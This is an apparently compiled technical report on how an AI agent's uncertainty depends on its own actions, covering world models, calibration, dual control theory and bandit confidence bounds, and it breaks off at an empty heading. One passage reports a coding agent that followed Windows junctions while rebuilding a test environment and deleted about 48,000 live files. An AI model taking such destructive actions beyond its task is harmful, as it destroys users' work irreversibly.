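# When an AI system's uncertainty depends on its own chosen actions

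## How an action can change what an agent is uncertain about

In artificial intelligence and control theory, an agent is a system that observes a situation, chooses an action and experiences the results. Much of what an agent has to predict is the effect of its own actions, so it chooses some of the inputs to its predictions, and its uncertainty depends partly on what it does. Most of the theory of prediction concerns a simpler case, in which the predictor doesn't choose the inputs, as when a weather model forecasts tomorrow's rain. Control theory, statistics, operations research and machine learning have all studied how an agent's uncertainty depends on its actions, mostly under different names.

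For example, a coding agent (a language model that runs commands on a computer to complete programming tasks) might need to clear a folder of temporary files before a test. It could use a common command that appears in many manuals and that it has used often, or it could use the project's own cleaning script, which has no documentation. The script may be faster, but it may also wipe settings that the common command leaves alone.

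The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose between the ordinary command and the script. *Decision-making under uncertainty* (Badings, Simão and colleagues, 2023) defines a policy as a function from the history of situations and actions to a probability distribution over actions. A policy can therefore be random. For example, the agent could use the ordinary command with 90% probability and the script with 10% probability.

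A world model is the part of an agent, or a separate model, that predicts what an action will lead to. In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, the Qwen Team (2026) trained one for computer terminals and other settings. Given the history of a terminal session and a new command, it writes out a prediction of what the computer will print. Another language model graded each prediction against the real output. In June 2026, the larger version scored 57.73 out of 100 on terminal output, against 53.69 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. World models can also be less explicit. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence*, a survey by Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), defines them by function, so they may predict pixels, hidden features or only rewards, as long as the predictions track how the environment changes in a form that can support decisions.

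After the agent runs a command, it sees the result. If it updates its world model on that result, it has outcome feedback, but it learns nothing directly about the command it didn't choose.

A developer's account from September 2026 describes a real case similar to this example. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports that a coding agent was rebuilding a testing environment for software that analyses stock-options data. The agent treated Windows junctions, which are pointers to files stored elsewhere, as ordinary folders, and followed them into the live working files. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* cites the developer's claim, from a Reddit post that has since disappeared, that the agent deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds. Deleting a folder is a very familiar command, but the junctions changed what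 it did here. How familiar an action is depends on the situation, so even a well-known command can be an unfamiliar choice in a new setting.

### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and the right data would reduce it. If an agent doesn't know whether a script wipes the settings, reading the code would settle it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome itself, and no further data removes it. If the script downloads a package, its running time will vary with network traffic however well the agent knows the script.

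Badings and colleagues illustrate aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty with a car. The same force can produce different speeds because of small effects too complicated to determine, and that variation is aleatoric. If the car's mass is known only to lie between 950 and 1,050 kilograms, the outcome is also epistemically uncertain, and weighing the car more precisely reduces that uncertainty. In *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning*, Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues (2022) define both kinds of uncertainty for a situation *s* and an action *a* together, written u_epist(s, a) and u_alea(s, a). An agent in a given situation therefore has a separate level of each kind for every action it could take. The survey *World Models* (2026) notes that epistemic uncertainty tends to be high for combinations of situation and action that the training data cover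 poorly.

The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less clear than the definitions suggest. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) objects that researchers use the two terms for more than two concepts, including noise in the data, a model's state of information and its predictive performance. *Position* (2025), a position paper on language-model agents, describes a dispute over uncertainty that a richer class of models would remove. One school calls it aleatoric because no model in the current class can reduce it, while another does not, because a model in a different class could. For an agent that chooses its own actions, the phrase "the right data" is a more pressing problem, since the agent's actions determine which data it gets.

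### Two routes from action to uncertainty

An action decides, to begin with, which prediction the agent relies on now. The world model may hold expectations about twenty commands, several of them badly wrong, but the agent stakes the task only on the one it runs. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Frontier*, prove an identity that makes this exact. Write J(π) for the average return, or total reward, that a policy π really earns, and Ĵ(π) for the return that the world model predicts for it. Then

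J(π) − Ĵ(π) = Σₜ E[Δₜ(s, a)]

where Δₜ(s, a) is the world model's error at step *t*: its error about the immediate reward, plus its error about the next situation, weighted by the value it places on possible next situations. The average E runs over the situations and actions that π actually reaches in the real world. An error about an action that π never takes adds nothing to the gap. Switch to another policy and the average runs over other errors, though nobody has touched the world model.

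General accuracy is a poor guide to how much these errors matter for a decision. The size of an error has to be compared with the advantage of one action over another. Suppose the world model predicts a 91 percent chance of success for the script and 90 percent for the ordinary command, and the true figures are reversed. Each prediction is off by one point, and the agent picks the worse action. Zhu and colleagues prove more generally that arbitrarily small errors can reverse the ranking of actions, and that a world model can be as wrong as possible about what happens next and still give every policy its correct value.

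An action also determines which data the agent will have later. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, isolates this effect in a small example with two places to look. At place 0, every observation is an independent fair coin flip. At place 1, the observation equals a hidden bit, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Someone who has only looked at place 0 has one bit of uncertainty about the result at place 1. All of it is epistemic, because anyone who knew the hidden bit would have none. Even a million more observations at place 0 would not reduce this uncertainty, but a single observation at place 1 would remove it.

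Young concludes that whether uncertainty is reducible depends on how the data are collected as well as on the uncertainty itself. Epistemic uncertainty is commonly defined as the part that more data removes, which tacitly assumes more data of the same kind. An agent's policy determines what kind of data it collects. If the agent has a 1 percent chance of looking at place 1 each time, the chance that it still knows nothing about the hidden bit after a hundred looks is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. The number of observations required is inversely proportional to how often the agent looks where the information is.

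New data can even create epistemic uncertainty, as another of Young's examples shows. An agent must predict one of two independent fair bits, and the other is hidden. Knowing the hidden bit would not help, so the agent's uncertainty is wholly aleatoric relative to that bit. Once a sensor reports whether the two bits differ, knowing the hidden bit would reveal the other exactly. The agent still has one bit of uncertainty about its prediction, but that uncertainty is now epistemic.

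A lack of data on untried actions can also go unnoticed. Zhu and colleagues ask whether, after a poor result, one can tell if the agent's decision rule or its world model was at fault. They construct a family of two-step worlds in which the correct division of blame ranges from all on the rule to all on the model, yet the recorded episodes look statistically identical, however many there are. The world model may be exact for every action the agent took, and the worlds differ only in actions it never tried. Someone therefore has to try those actions to tell the worlds apart.

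The two routes often conflict. The agent can predict the result of the ordinary command well but learns little from running it, while it predicts the script's result poorly but may learn a lot from running it. Bandit theory treats this conflict as a tradeoff between exploration and exploitation.

### Decision-dependent uncertainty in operations research

Operations researchers, who plan factories, supply chains and networks, call uncertainty of this sort decision-dependent or endogenous, and distinguish decisions that change an outcome's distribution from decisions that only reveal information. *Network Flexibility Design Under Endogenous Uncertainty* (2026) traces the division to work by Goel and Grossmann in 2006. Zhang and Feng, in *A Unified Framework for Adjustable Robust Optimization with Endogenous Uncertainty*, refine it into three types:

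| Type | What the decision does | Company example | Coding-agent example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alters the probability distribution | A new price shifts demand for a product | Editing a configuration file changes the odds that a build succeeds |
| 2a | Determines whether and when the uncertain quantity comes to exist | Demand exists only if the company launches the product | A build has a running time only if the agent starts it |
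| 2b | Determines whether and when the true value comes to light | A contract fixes when the customer orders | Reading the script shows what it would delete |

One decision can be of several types. In Zhang and Feng's main example, an investor does not know what capacity a large factory will achieve, and may first build a small pilot plant. The pilot's capacity exists only if the investor builds the pilot (type 2a), and observing it narrows the range of plausible capacities for the large factory (type 2b). The pilot does not change the large factory. Running the undocumented script, by contrast, both shows the agent what the script does and changes the files. Reading the script first would give some of the information without changing the files.

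Zhang and Feng treat learning as conditioning a distribution, never as altering the underlying one. *A Two-Stage Stochastic Facility Location Problem with Endogenous Demand Learning* (2026) instead classifies learning with the decisions that affect a distribution. In its model, a planner pays to sample demand before choosing where to build, and the sampling decision sets the variance of demand. The two treatments are compatible because they refer to different distributions. Sampling changes the planner's beliefs about customers but not the customers themselves. This distinction matters for agents because an action that makes an outcome more predictable may have improved the agent's world model or simplified the world itself.

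### Calibration, calibration error and coverage

Calibration is the usual standard for stated probabilities. A predictor is calibrated on a specified population of inputs if, among predictions given probability *p*, a fraction *p* come true. For example, it rains on 60 percent of the days for which a calibrated forecaster gives a 60 percent chance of rain (Gopalan and Hu, 2025, *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*).

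Suppose the coding agent runs ten commands and states beforehand how likely each is to succeed. Suppose also that these ten are the entire population, so there is no sampling error.

| Commands | Stated probability | Number | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documented | 0.8 | 4 | 4 |
| Documented | 0.6 | 3 | 3 |
| Undocumented | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| Undocumented | 0.6 | 2 | 0 |

Four of the five commands at 0.8 succeeded, as did three of the five at 0.6, so the agent is perfectly calibrated on these ten inputs. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between stated confidence and observed frequency across confidence bins, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. Here it is ½ × |0.8 − 0.8| + ½ × |0.6 − 0.6| = 0.

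None of the three undocumented commands succeeded, so the ECE on those alone is ⅓ × 0.8 + ⅔ × 0.6, or about 0.67. On the seven documented commands it is about 0.29, because the agent underestimated its chance of success there. The errors run in opposite directions and cancel in the full set. These calculations use the same predictor and predictions on different sets of commands. A policy that always chose undocumented commands would have an ECE of about 0.67.

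The computation did not use the column that separates documented from undocumented commands. Calibration depends only on the pairs of prediction and outcome, as *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) points out, so one can check it without knowing the inputs. This is convenient, but it also means the check can miss a subgroup whose predictions are miscalibrated. Gopalan and Hu give the example of a medical risk score that is calibrated for patients in general but miscalibrated for a small group with a particular history.

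Calibration doesn't guarantee accuracy. An agent that gave each of the ten commands a 70 percent chance of success would also be calibrated, but its predictions would be useless for choosing among them. Simeone (2026) warns in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* that the ECE also depends on how the predictions are binned. If three of the commands at 0.8 and four of those at 0.6 had succeeded, the ECE would be 0.2 with two bins but 0 with a single bin holding all ten.

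For predictions that are ranges or sets, the corresponding measure is coverage, which is how often the range or set contains the true outcome. If the agent also gives a range for each command's running time, and nine of the ten ranges contain the true time, coverage is 90 percent. If the miss was on an undocumented command, coverage is 100 percent for the seven documented commands and 67 percent for the three undocumented ones. Simeone distinguishes coverage that holds for each observation from the weaker kind that holds on average over observations.

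Simeone also proves that an agent acting on a calibrated predictor as if it were the truth does as well, on average, as any agent that sees only the predictor's output, and can calculate its expected performance from the predictions. The proof assumes a fixed distribution of states and observations that the agent cannot modify. A similar condition applies to test scores. The commands in the Qwen Team's terminal test came from runs by Anthropic's Claude models, so the score of 57.73 measures predictions about actions that other agents chose.

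### The two questions

Do agents drift toward actions whose consequences their world models cannot predict? Drift means that chosen actions have larger prediction error than actions drawn at random from those available in the same situation. Write e(s, a) for the error of the world model's prediction about action *a* in situation *s*, and A(s) for the set of available actions. The drift of a policy π in situation *s* is

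D(s) = (average of e(s, a) when π picks *a*) − (average of e(s, a) over all *a* in A(s))

and an agent drifts if D(s) is positive on average over the situations it meets. Say four commands are available, with errors of 0.02, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.40. A random pick has an average error of 0.13. An agent that splits its choices evenly between the first and the last has an average error of 0.21, so it drifts by 0.08. An agent that always takes the first has a drift of −0.11: it keeps to what it can predict.

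D(s) compares actions within one situation because hard tasks raise the error of every action, and an agent should not count as drifting just because its tasks are hard. As a result, D(s) misses a slower effect, in which earlier actions lead the agent into situations where all its predictions are poor. For a fair comparison, A(s) should include only sensible candidate actions, because a coding agent can type any string and most random strings produce an easily predicted error message. Finally, an error measured against observed outcomes includes aleatoric noise, so an agent that prefers actions with random outcomes would appear to drift even with a perfect world model. Measuring against the true outcome probabilities avoids this, but those are rarely known outside simulations.

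The other question is whether good calibration on typical inputs implies anything about calibration on inputs the agent selects itself. Let P be the population used to test the predictor, and Q the population of situations and actions that the agent's policy produces. What does a small expected calibration error (ECE) on P imply about the ECE on Q, and under what conditions on the policy? The same question applies to coverage. Wang and colleagues list this among the open problems for robots, noting that developers usually measure uncertainty on held-out data from the training distribution, while the controller steers toward states where the model predicted a benefit.

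How well an agent can predict the results of its actions is a separate question from how well calibrated it is. An agent could drift toward undocumented scripts and give each a 50 percent chance of working. If half of them work, it is calibrated even though it can barely predict what any one script will do. Another agent could keep to commands it predicts well and still be overconfident, stating 99 percent where 95 would be correct.

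## Control: caution and probing when the effect of an action is unknown

Control theory is the study of how to steer a system, such as a ship or a paper machine, by measuring its output and adjusting its input. A controller often has to act before anyone knows how strongly the system will respond. In 1960 the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum pointed out that such a controller has to both steer the system towards a target and find out how the system responds. Every action affects both tasks. Feldbaum called this dual control, and Åström (2018) summarizes the idea as "Control should be probing as well as directing" in *Adaptive Control*, a lecture on the field's history.

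Most adaptive controllers just update their estimates from whatever data their past actions happened to produce. Klenske and Hennig (2015) write in *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* that a dual controller also takes future observations into account, so it can choose an action partly for what the result will reveal.

### The certainty-equivalent action and the cautious action

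The standard example is an integrator, a system whose output stays where it is until something pushes it. The water level in a tank behaves like this. Let *y* be the level's distance from its target and *u* the adjustment to a valve. The next level is

y′ = y + b·u + e

where *e* is a random disturbance with mean zero and variance *s²*. The gain *b* is the effect of one unit of adjustment, and the controller doesn't know it. It has only an estimate with mean *m* and variance *P*.

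For a given action u, the next output has mean y + mu and variance s² + u²P. The s² term is aleatoric and the same for every action, while the u²P term is epistemic and grows with the square of the action. The output is therefore most predictable when the system does nothing, and much less predictable after a large adjustment than after a small one.

A certainty-equivalent controller treats *m* as the true gain. It picks the action that would bring the expected output exactly to the target, u = −y/m. A cautious controller instead minimizes the expected squared distance from the target at the next step:

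E[y′²] = (y + mu)² + u²P + s²

Setting the derivative with respect to *u* to zero gives u = −my/(m² + P). The term u²P penalizes large actions, much as pessimism in reinforcement learning penalizes uncertain ones. As *P* approaches zero, the cautious action approaches the certainty-equivalent one.

Suppose y = 1, m = 0.5, P = 1 and s² = 1. The last column below shows how often the next output would fall within a 95 percent interval that accounts for the disturbance but not the uncertainty about *b*, if the disturbance and *b* are both normally distributed.

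| Controller | Action | Expected cost | Variance of the next output | Variance of *b* afterwards | Coverage of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0 | 2.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 95% |
| Cautious | −0.4 | 1.8 | 1.16 | 0.86 | 93% |
| Certainty-equivalent | −2 | 5.0 | 5.00 | 0.20 | 62% |

The certainty-equivalent controller does far worse than no controller. Its expected cost would be 1 if *b* were 0.5, but the true expected cost is 5. The controller divides by *m*, so a low estimate of the gain leads to a very large action, and larger actions have less predictable results.

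We can answer both of the report's questions, about drift and coverage, for this example. We measure drift by treating all values between −2 and 2 as equally likely candidate actions and counting only the error due to not knowing *b*, which is u²P. A random action has an average error of 1.33. The certainty-equivalent action has an error of 4, so its drift towards unpredictable actions is 2.67. The cautious action has an error of 0.16, so its drift is −1.17. An interval that ignores the uncertainty about *b* has exactly the intended coverage when tested with the valve left alone, but it misses the outcome more than a third of the time at the certainty-equivalent action.

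### Why planning ahead favours probing

The cautious action is the best one if the controller has a single step left. With more steps to come, it also matters how much the controller will know about *b* afterwards. If *b* is constant and everything is normally distributed, its variance after an action *u* is

P′ = s²P / (s² + u²P)

An action of zero leaves the variance unchanged, and larger actions reduce it more. In the example, the certainty-equivalent action controls the system poorly but is very informative. It removes 80 percent of the variance, compared with 14 percent for the cautious action.

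Dynamic programming, a method that Richard Bellman developed in the 1950s, finds the best compromise by working backwards. With one step left, the cautious action is optimal and the expected cost is s² + Py²/(m² + P). The controller can then evaluate each possible earlier action by adding its immediate cost to the expected cost of the final step, averaged over what it might have learned by then. For the same starting values with two steps to go, a numerical calculation gives a best first action of about −0.67. The adjustment beyond the cautious action of −0.4 is probing. It raises the expected cost of the first step by about 0.09 and lowers that of the second by about 0.19.

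The same method works in principle for any horizon, but the calculation quickly becomes too large. The controller has to plan over everything that describes its current knowledge (here *y*, *m* and *P*), which control theorists call the hyperstate. Klenske and Hennig show that even the two-step problem has no closed-form solution, because the second action depends on the first observation through a ratio of polynomials. In realistic systems the hyperstate has many dimensions, and Åström (1987) notes in *Adaptive Control* that only very simple cases can be solved numerically.

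One of those cases is the integrator, whose dual control law Åström and Helmersson (1986) computed in *Dual Control of an Integrator with Unknown Gain*. Rescaling leaves only two quantities to track: the distance from the target relative to the noise (y/s) and the estimated gain relative to its uncertainty (m/√P). According to Åström's 1987 paper, the optimal controller behaves much like the cautious one when the output is far from the target, but acts more strongly when the estimate is poor and the output is only moderately off target. This difference makes sense because a large error already calls for an action big enough to be informative.

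### How a cautious controller stops acting

Caution causes more trouble if the gain changes over time. Suppose *b* drifts at random, adding 0.2 to its variance at every step. After the cautious action in the example, the variance falls from 1 to 0.86, and the drift then raises it to 1.06, so *b* is more uncertain than it was before the action. The controller's next action will be smaller for the same error and will therefore provide less information about *b*.

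The cautious controller can learn only a limited amount per step. Its action satisfies |u|P < |my|, so one step reduces the variance of *b* by less than m²y²/s², which is 0.25y² when m = 0.5 and s² = 1. With these values, whenever the output is within about 0.89 of the target, drift adds more variance than the action can remove, whatever the current value of *P*. If the output and the estimated gain both stay near 0.5, the variance rises from 1 to about 2.5 in ten steps, while the action shrinks from −0.20 to −0.09.

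Control theorists call this the turn-off phenomenon, a name that goes back at least to Wittenmark's *On the Turn Off Phenomenon in Adaptive Control* (1971). In an integrator, it often ends by itself because disturbances eventually push the output so far from the target that the controller takes a larger action. But if the estimated gain falls to zero, a cautious controller takes no action however far the output is from the target, so it gets no data that could correct the estimate, even if the true gain has since become large. *Stochastic Adaptive Control* (2025), a university lecture from DTU Compute, therefore recommends cautious controllers for systems with constant or nearly constant parameters and advises against them where parameters vary.

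A dual controller avoids this by probing when its estimate is poor. In a simulation in Åström's 1987 paper, the gain of the integrator varied tenfold in size and changed sign halfway through. A sign change is especially hard to handle because actions that used to reduce the error now increase it, so no controller with a fixed response works for both signs. The dual controller had little difficulty, and switched between caution and probing as the gain passed through zero. Cervin (1998), in *Dual Control of an Integrator Using Neuro-Dynamic Programming*, approximated such a controller with a small neural network, which performed much better than both the cautious and the certainty-equivalent controllers when the gain varied over time.

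The turn-off phenomenon is also a reason to be wary of low drift. The cautious controller's choices look good at any given moment, but its model of the actions it doesn't take gets worse over time.

### The uncertainty threshold principle

Probing only helps if there is something to learn. Athans, Ku and Gershwin (1977), in *The uncertainty threshold principle*, showed that randomness in a system's parameters can make long-run control impossible. In the simplest version the state *x* follows

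x′ = a·x + b·u

and both *a* and *b* take new random values at each step, independent of the past. The controller knows their distributions but not the next values. This uncertainty is aleatoric, so probing is useless.

To see where the threshold comes from, ask how small the controller can make the expected squared state after one step. Choosing *u* to minimize E[(ax + bu)²] gives x² multiplied by

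E[a²] − E[ab]² / E[b²]

The controller can shrink the expected squared state at each step if this factor is below 1, but if the factor is above 1, the expected squared state grows whatever the controller does. The same factor governs the backward recursion for the optimal cost. *Explicit Solution for Constrained Stochastic Linear-Quadratic Control with Multiplicative Noise* (2017) gives a more general form of this recursion.

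When *a* is fixed and *b* has mean *m* and variance *P*, the condition becomes *a*²*P*/(*m*² + *P*) < 1. For an integrator (*a* = 1), the left side is below 1 whenever *m* is nonzero. With *m* = 0.5 and *P* = 1, it equals 0.8*a*². If the state grows by 10 percent per step without control (*a* = 1.1), this factor is 0.97 and control is just possible. If it grows by 20 percent (*a* = 1.2), the factor is 1.15, and the expected squared state grows more than a thousandfold over fifty steps even under the best policy.

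In *Stochastic Control with Affine Dynamics and Extended Quadratic Costs*, Barratt and Boyd (2018) reproduced the effect numerically for a system in which *a* averaged 1.1 and *b* averaged 1. They computed the optimal cost over fifty steps for different amounts of randomness in *a*, in *b* and in both. The cost converged when the variances were small and diverged when they were too large.

Over long horizons, then, whether an optimal plan exists depends on how predictable the effects of actions are. If uncertainty about those effects is below the threshold, a controller can plan over an unlimited future at a finite cost per step. Above the threshold, the cost of even the best plan grows without limit as the horizon lengthens, so the infinite-horizon problem has no solution, and better computation would not help.

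The result depends on measuring performance by the expected square, which rare but enormous deviations can dominate. *Control Capacity* (Ranade and Sahai, 2017) generalizes it to other measures. The paper defines a system's control capacity as the highest rate, in bits per step, at which a controller can remove uncertainty from the system. It proves that a controller can stabilize the system only if this capacity exceeds the logarithm of the system's growth factor per step. For expected squares, this condition gives the original threshold. In the example above, the capacity is ½log₂(1 + m²/P), or about 0.16 bits per step. That is more than the 0.14 bits needed for growth of 10 percent per step, but less than the 0.26 bits needed for 20 percent.

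The principle applies fully only to parameters that change completely at every step. If *b* is constant, a controller can learn it, which lowers *P* and makes the threshold less restrictive. Slowly drifting parameters fall between these cases, and the controller's probing partly determines how much uncertainty it faces.

### The dual effect

Not every control problem needs probing. In the 1970s Yaakov Bar-Shalom and Edison Tse worked out a test for when it does. A control has a dual effect if it changes how uncertain the controller will be about the state, as well as the state itself. The integrator with unknown gain has one, because P′ depends on *u*. (The unknown gain counts as part of the state here.)

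In a linear system with known parameters and normally distributed noise, the controller's actions don't affect its uncertainty. Noisy sensors may leave the controller unsure where the system is, but an action shifts all the possible positions by the same known amount, so their spread stays the same. The controller can therefore estimate the position as accurately as if it had never acted, and it can choose actions as if that estimate were exact.

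Bar-Shalom and Tse concluded that, for linear systems with quadratic costs, certainty equivalence is optimal exactly when control has no dual effect on the variance of the estimation error. Corva (2026), in *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference*, recounts that Derpich and Yüksel found counterexamples to one direction of this claim, systems in which control influences the error variance but certainty equivalence is still optimal. So even when actions change what the controller will know, probing isn't always worthwhile.

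Corva shows that a dual effect can arise even in a linear system with known parameters, if the sensor's accuracy depends on where the system is, as when a sign is easier to read from nearby. In the example, the controller's prediction of the next position has a variance of 2 whichever action it takes, and the sensor's noise variance at position *x* is 1 + x². An action of 0 leaves the expected position at 0, where the noise variance is 1, while an action of 2 moves it to 2, where the noise variance is 5. The measurement reduces the variance of the position to about 0.67 in the first case and 1.43 in the second, which corresponds to 0.55 and 0.17 nats of information (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

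In the integrator, a large action is informative, but its result is hard to predict. Corva's example separates these two effects. Both actions lead to equally predictable positions, and they differ only in how much the controller learns afterwards. An agent that picked the action with the most predictable result would have no reason to prefer either.

Corva proves that no ordinary Kalman filter (the standard estimator for linear systems) with noise levels fixed in advance can reproduce such an agent's estimates, provided its actions can take it to positions where the sensor's accuracy differs. The proof applies to agents that approximate their uncertainty by a normal distribution, using the noise level at the predicted position. The exact distribution isn't normal when the noise depends on the state, and Corva leaves open whether the exact distribution shows a dual effect in the strict sense.

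### When certainty equivalence is good enough

Certainty equivalence has a good record in practice, even though it looks reckless in the integrator example. The self-tuning regulator, which Åström and Wittenmark described in 1973, continuously estimates a system's parameters and acts as if the estimates were exact. Åström reports in his lecture that one such regulator raised the power of an ore crusher in northern Sweden from 170 to 200 kilowatts, while engineers supervised it by telephone from 1,400 kilometres away.

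The difference comes from the accuracy of the estimate. In the integrator example, the standard deviation of the gain was twice its mean. If the variance of *b* is 0.01 instead of 1, the expected cost is 1.040 for the certainty-equivalent action and 1.038 for the cautious action, compared with 1 for a controller that knows *b* exactly. The loss from certainty equivalence, y²P/m², is proportional to the squared error of the estimate, so halving the error cuts the loss to a quarter. Mania, Tu and Recht proved in 2019 that the loss shrinks in the same way for linear-quadratic control in general, once the estimates are accurate enough.

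A certainty-equivalent controller still needs informative data. Suppose *a* and *b* are both unknown constants and the controller always responds with u = −kx. The state then follows x′ = (a − bk)x plus noise, so the data determine only the combination a − bk, which is a known difficulty in closed-loop identification. Adding a small random signal to the action makes it possible to estimate *a* and *b* separately.

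One way to set the size of this signal is to let its variance *v* fall as 1/√t, where *t* is the number of steps taken. Probing adds a loss proportional to *v* at each step, and the squared error of the estimates is inversely proportional to the total variance injected so far. That total grows as √t, so the squared error also falls as 1/√t. Over *T* steps, the losses from probing and estimation error add up to an amount proportional to √T. This sum is the regret, the extra loss compared with a controller that knew the system from the start, and its average per step falls towards zero. Simchowitz and Foster proved in 2020 that no method can improve on the √T rate in general when the whole system is unknown, and that certainty equivalence with simple random probing achieves it, up to logarithmic factors.

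So a controller with enough time doesn't need Feldbaum's full calculation. But the guarantee assumes that the system stays fixed and that the controller starts with a stabilizing policy. It also concerns growth over many steps and provides little assurance about the first few, when estimates are poor and a single large action can do damage. The case for deliberate dual control is strongest in that early period and in systems that keep changing.

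Since the exact solution is out of reach there, engineers approximate it. Wittenmark (2002), in *Adaptive dual control*, explains that many methods start from a cautious controller and add a term for the quality of the next estimate to the function it minimizes. The term has to depend on the action the controller is about to choose, or it would have no effect on the choice. In the integrator, for example, a controller could minimize E[y′²] + λP′, where λ sets how much weight it gives to a better estimate of *b*.

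Other methods keep the planning but simplify it. Klenske and Hennig extend a method that Tse and Bar-Shalom published in 1973. The controller first plans a path as if its estimates were exact. It then approximates how uncertainty and expected observations would change the loss from staying near that path. It repeats both steps for different immediate actions and takes the action with the lowest total loss. Model-predictive control, which is widely used in industry, also replans at every step and carries out only the first action of each plan. A dual version compares plans partly by how much each is expected to improve the estimates.

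Klenske and Hennig argue that this kind of planning matters most when a controller has a single, continuous run and can't return to a known starting point. If the same problem restarts many times, simpler rules can work well, such as adding a bonus to the value of uncertain options.

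## Bandits: confidence bounds for actions the learner picks itself

Bandit theory studies a simpler problem than control, and its central idea is a bonus for uncertain options. Herbert Robbins introduced the multi-armed bandit problem, named after slot machines, in 1952. A learner repeatedly picks one of *K* actions and receives a random reward, whose average is fixed for each action but unknown to the learner. Actions don't change the world, so a pick affects only the immediate reward and what the learner knows afterwards. The regret of a round is the average reward of the best action minus that of the action picked.

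### UCB and Thompson sampling

A learner using the upper-confidence-bound rule (UCB) keeps an interval for each action's average reward. In every round it picks the action whose interval has the highest upper end, observes the reward and recomputes the interval. An action's upper end can be the highest because its estimated reward is high or because the learner has rarely tried it.

Say the coding agent has to clear temporary files many times. Its reward is the number of minutes it saves, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1. It has run the ordinary command 100 times, with an average reward of 0.6, and the undocumented script 10 times, with an average of 0.3. *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári, 2011) gives confidence intervals that hold for all actions and all rounds at once. At 95 percent confidence, these are 0.6 ±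 0.36 for the command and 0.3 ± 1.09 for the script. The upper ends are 0.96 and 1.39, so UCB picks the script despite its lower average.

If each interval contains its action's true average, this rule limits how much the learner loses by exploring. The best action's true average is no higher than the upper end of its interval, which is no higher than the upper end of the chosen action's interval. The chosen action's true average is at most two margins below that upper end. The round's regret is therefore at most twice the chosen action's margin, or 2.18 minutes here. UCB can lose a lot in a round only by picking an action it is very uncertain about, and trying that action also provides a lot of information.

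If the script is really 0.3 minutes worse than the command, the bound that Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues prove implies that, with 95 percent probability, the agent will run the script at most about 1,000 times, however long the agent continues. In the other 5 percent of cases the regret may keep growing, so the result is compatible with Lai and Robbins's 1985 proof that the expected regret of a generally good algorithm must grow at least logarithmically.

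In Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, the learner randomly draws one plausible average for each action from its current beliefs and picks the action with the highest draw, rather than the one with the highest upper confidence bound. With the figures above and no other prior information, the agent would pick the script about 18 percent of the time. Language models have neither rule built in, so how much they explore has to be measured.

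UCB drifts towards unpredictable actions at first. The expected squared error of the estimated average is 0.1 for the script and 0.01 for the command, so picking the script gives a drift of 0.045. After 1,000 runs of the script and 9,000 of the command, both errors are tiny and UCB picks the command almost every time, so its drift is slightly negative, about −0.0004.

### Why the ordinary interval fails

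An ordinary 95 percent interval contains the true value 95 percent of the time for one action with a fixed number of trials. But if a learner tries 20 equally good actions equally often and then picks the one with the highest estimate, the ordinary interval for that action contains the true value only about 60 percent of the time, because the learner has picked the action with the luckiest results. Widening every interval from 1.96 to 3.02 standard errors would fix this, because all 20 would then contain their true values at once with roughly 95 percent probability.

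That correction isn't enough if earlier results also determine how often the learner tries each action. In *Near-optimal inference in adaptive linear regression*, Khamaru, Deshpande and colleagues (2021) simulated a learner with two actions, both with an average reward of 0.3. The learner explored at random with probability 0.1 and otherwise picked the action that looked better. Over 5,000 runs of 1,000 rounds, the standardized error of an action's estimate was far from normally distributed, so intervals based on the normal distribution were invalid.

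The learner picked a given action most of the time in some runs and rarely in others. If an action did badly at first by chance, the learner neglected it, so its estimated value stayed too low. If the action did well at first by chance, the learner tried it more often, which corrected the estimate. The number of trials was therefore related to the error in the estimate.

Specialists have overlooked this dependence too. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues name three earlier papers that treated later actions as independent of earlier results.

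### The self-normalized bound

With many actions, a learner has to generalize from one to another. In a linear bandit, a list of *d* numbers, the feature vector *x*, describes each action, and its average reward is the inner product ⟨x, θ⟩ with an unknown vector θ. The learner estimates θ by regularized least squares. Let

V = I + Σ xₛxₛᵀ

where the sum runs over the actions taken so far and the identity matrix *I* is the regularization. The uncertainty of an action is w(x) = √(xᵀV⁻¹x), which is small if the learner has often taken actions with similar features.

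Suppose the noise has standard deviation 1, and δ is the permitted probability of failure. If someone chose all the actions in advance, the error in the estimated reward of one given action would be at most

w(x) · √(2 log(2/δ))

with probability 1 − δ, leaving aside a small bias from regularization. For actions chosen as the data come in, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues prove the bound

w(x) · (‖θ‖ + √(2 log(1/δ) + log det V))

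The determinant of *V* measures how much information the learner has collected across all directions. With features of length at most 1, the logarithm of the determinant is at most d·log(1 + T/d) after *T* rounds. For d = 10, T = 10,000, δ = 0.05 and ‖θ‖ = 1, the multiplier of w(x) is 2.7 in the fixed case and at most 9.7 in the adaptive case. The adaptive multiplier is larger partly because its bound gives a stronger guarantee, covering every action and every round at once.

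The proof works because the learner can react to past noise but can't anticipate future noise. A gambler who bets that the noise will push the estimate in a particular direction can't expect a profit, because the noise averages zero whatever action the learner has just picked. The chance that the gambler's money ever grows twentyfold is therefore at most 5 percent. A large error in that direction would have made the gambler rich, so it is unlikely. Averaging over gamblers for all directions adds the term log det *V*. The bound is called self-normalized because it measures the error with *V*, which comes from the same actions.

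### How much of the extra width is unavoidable

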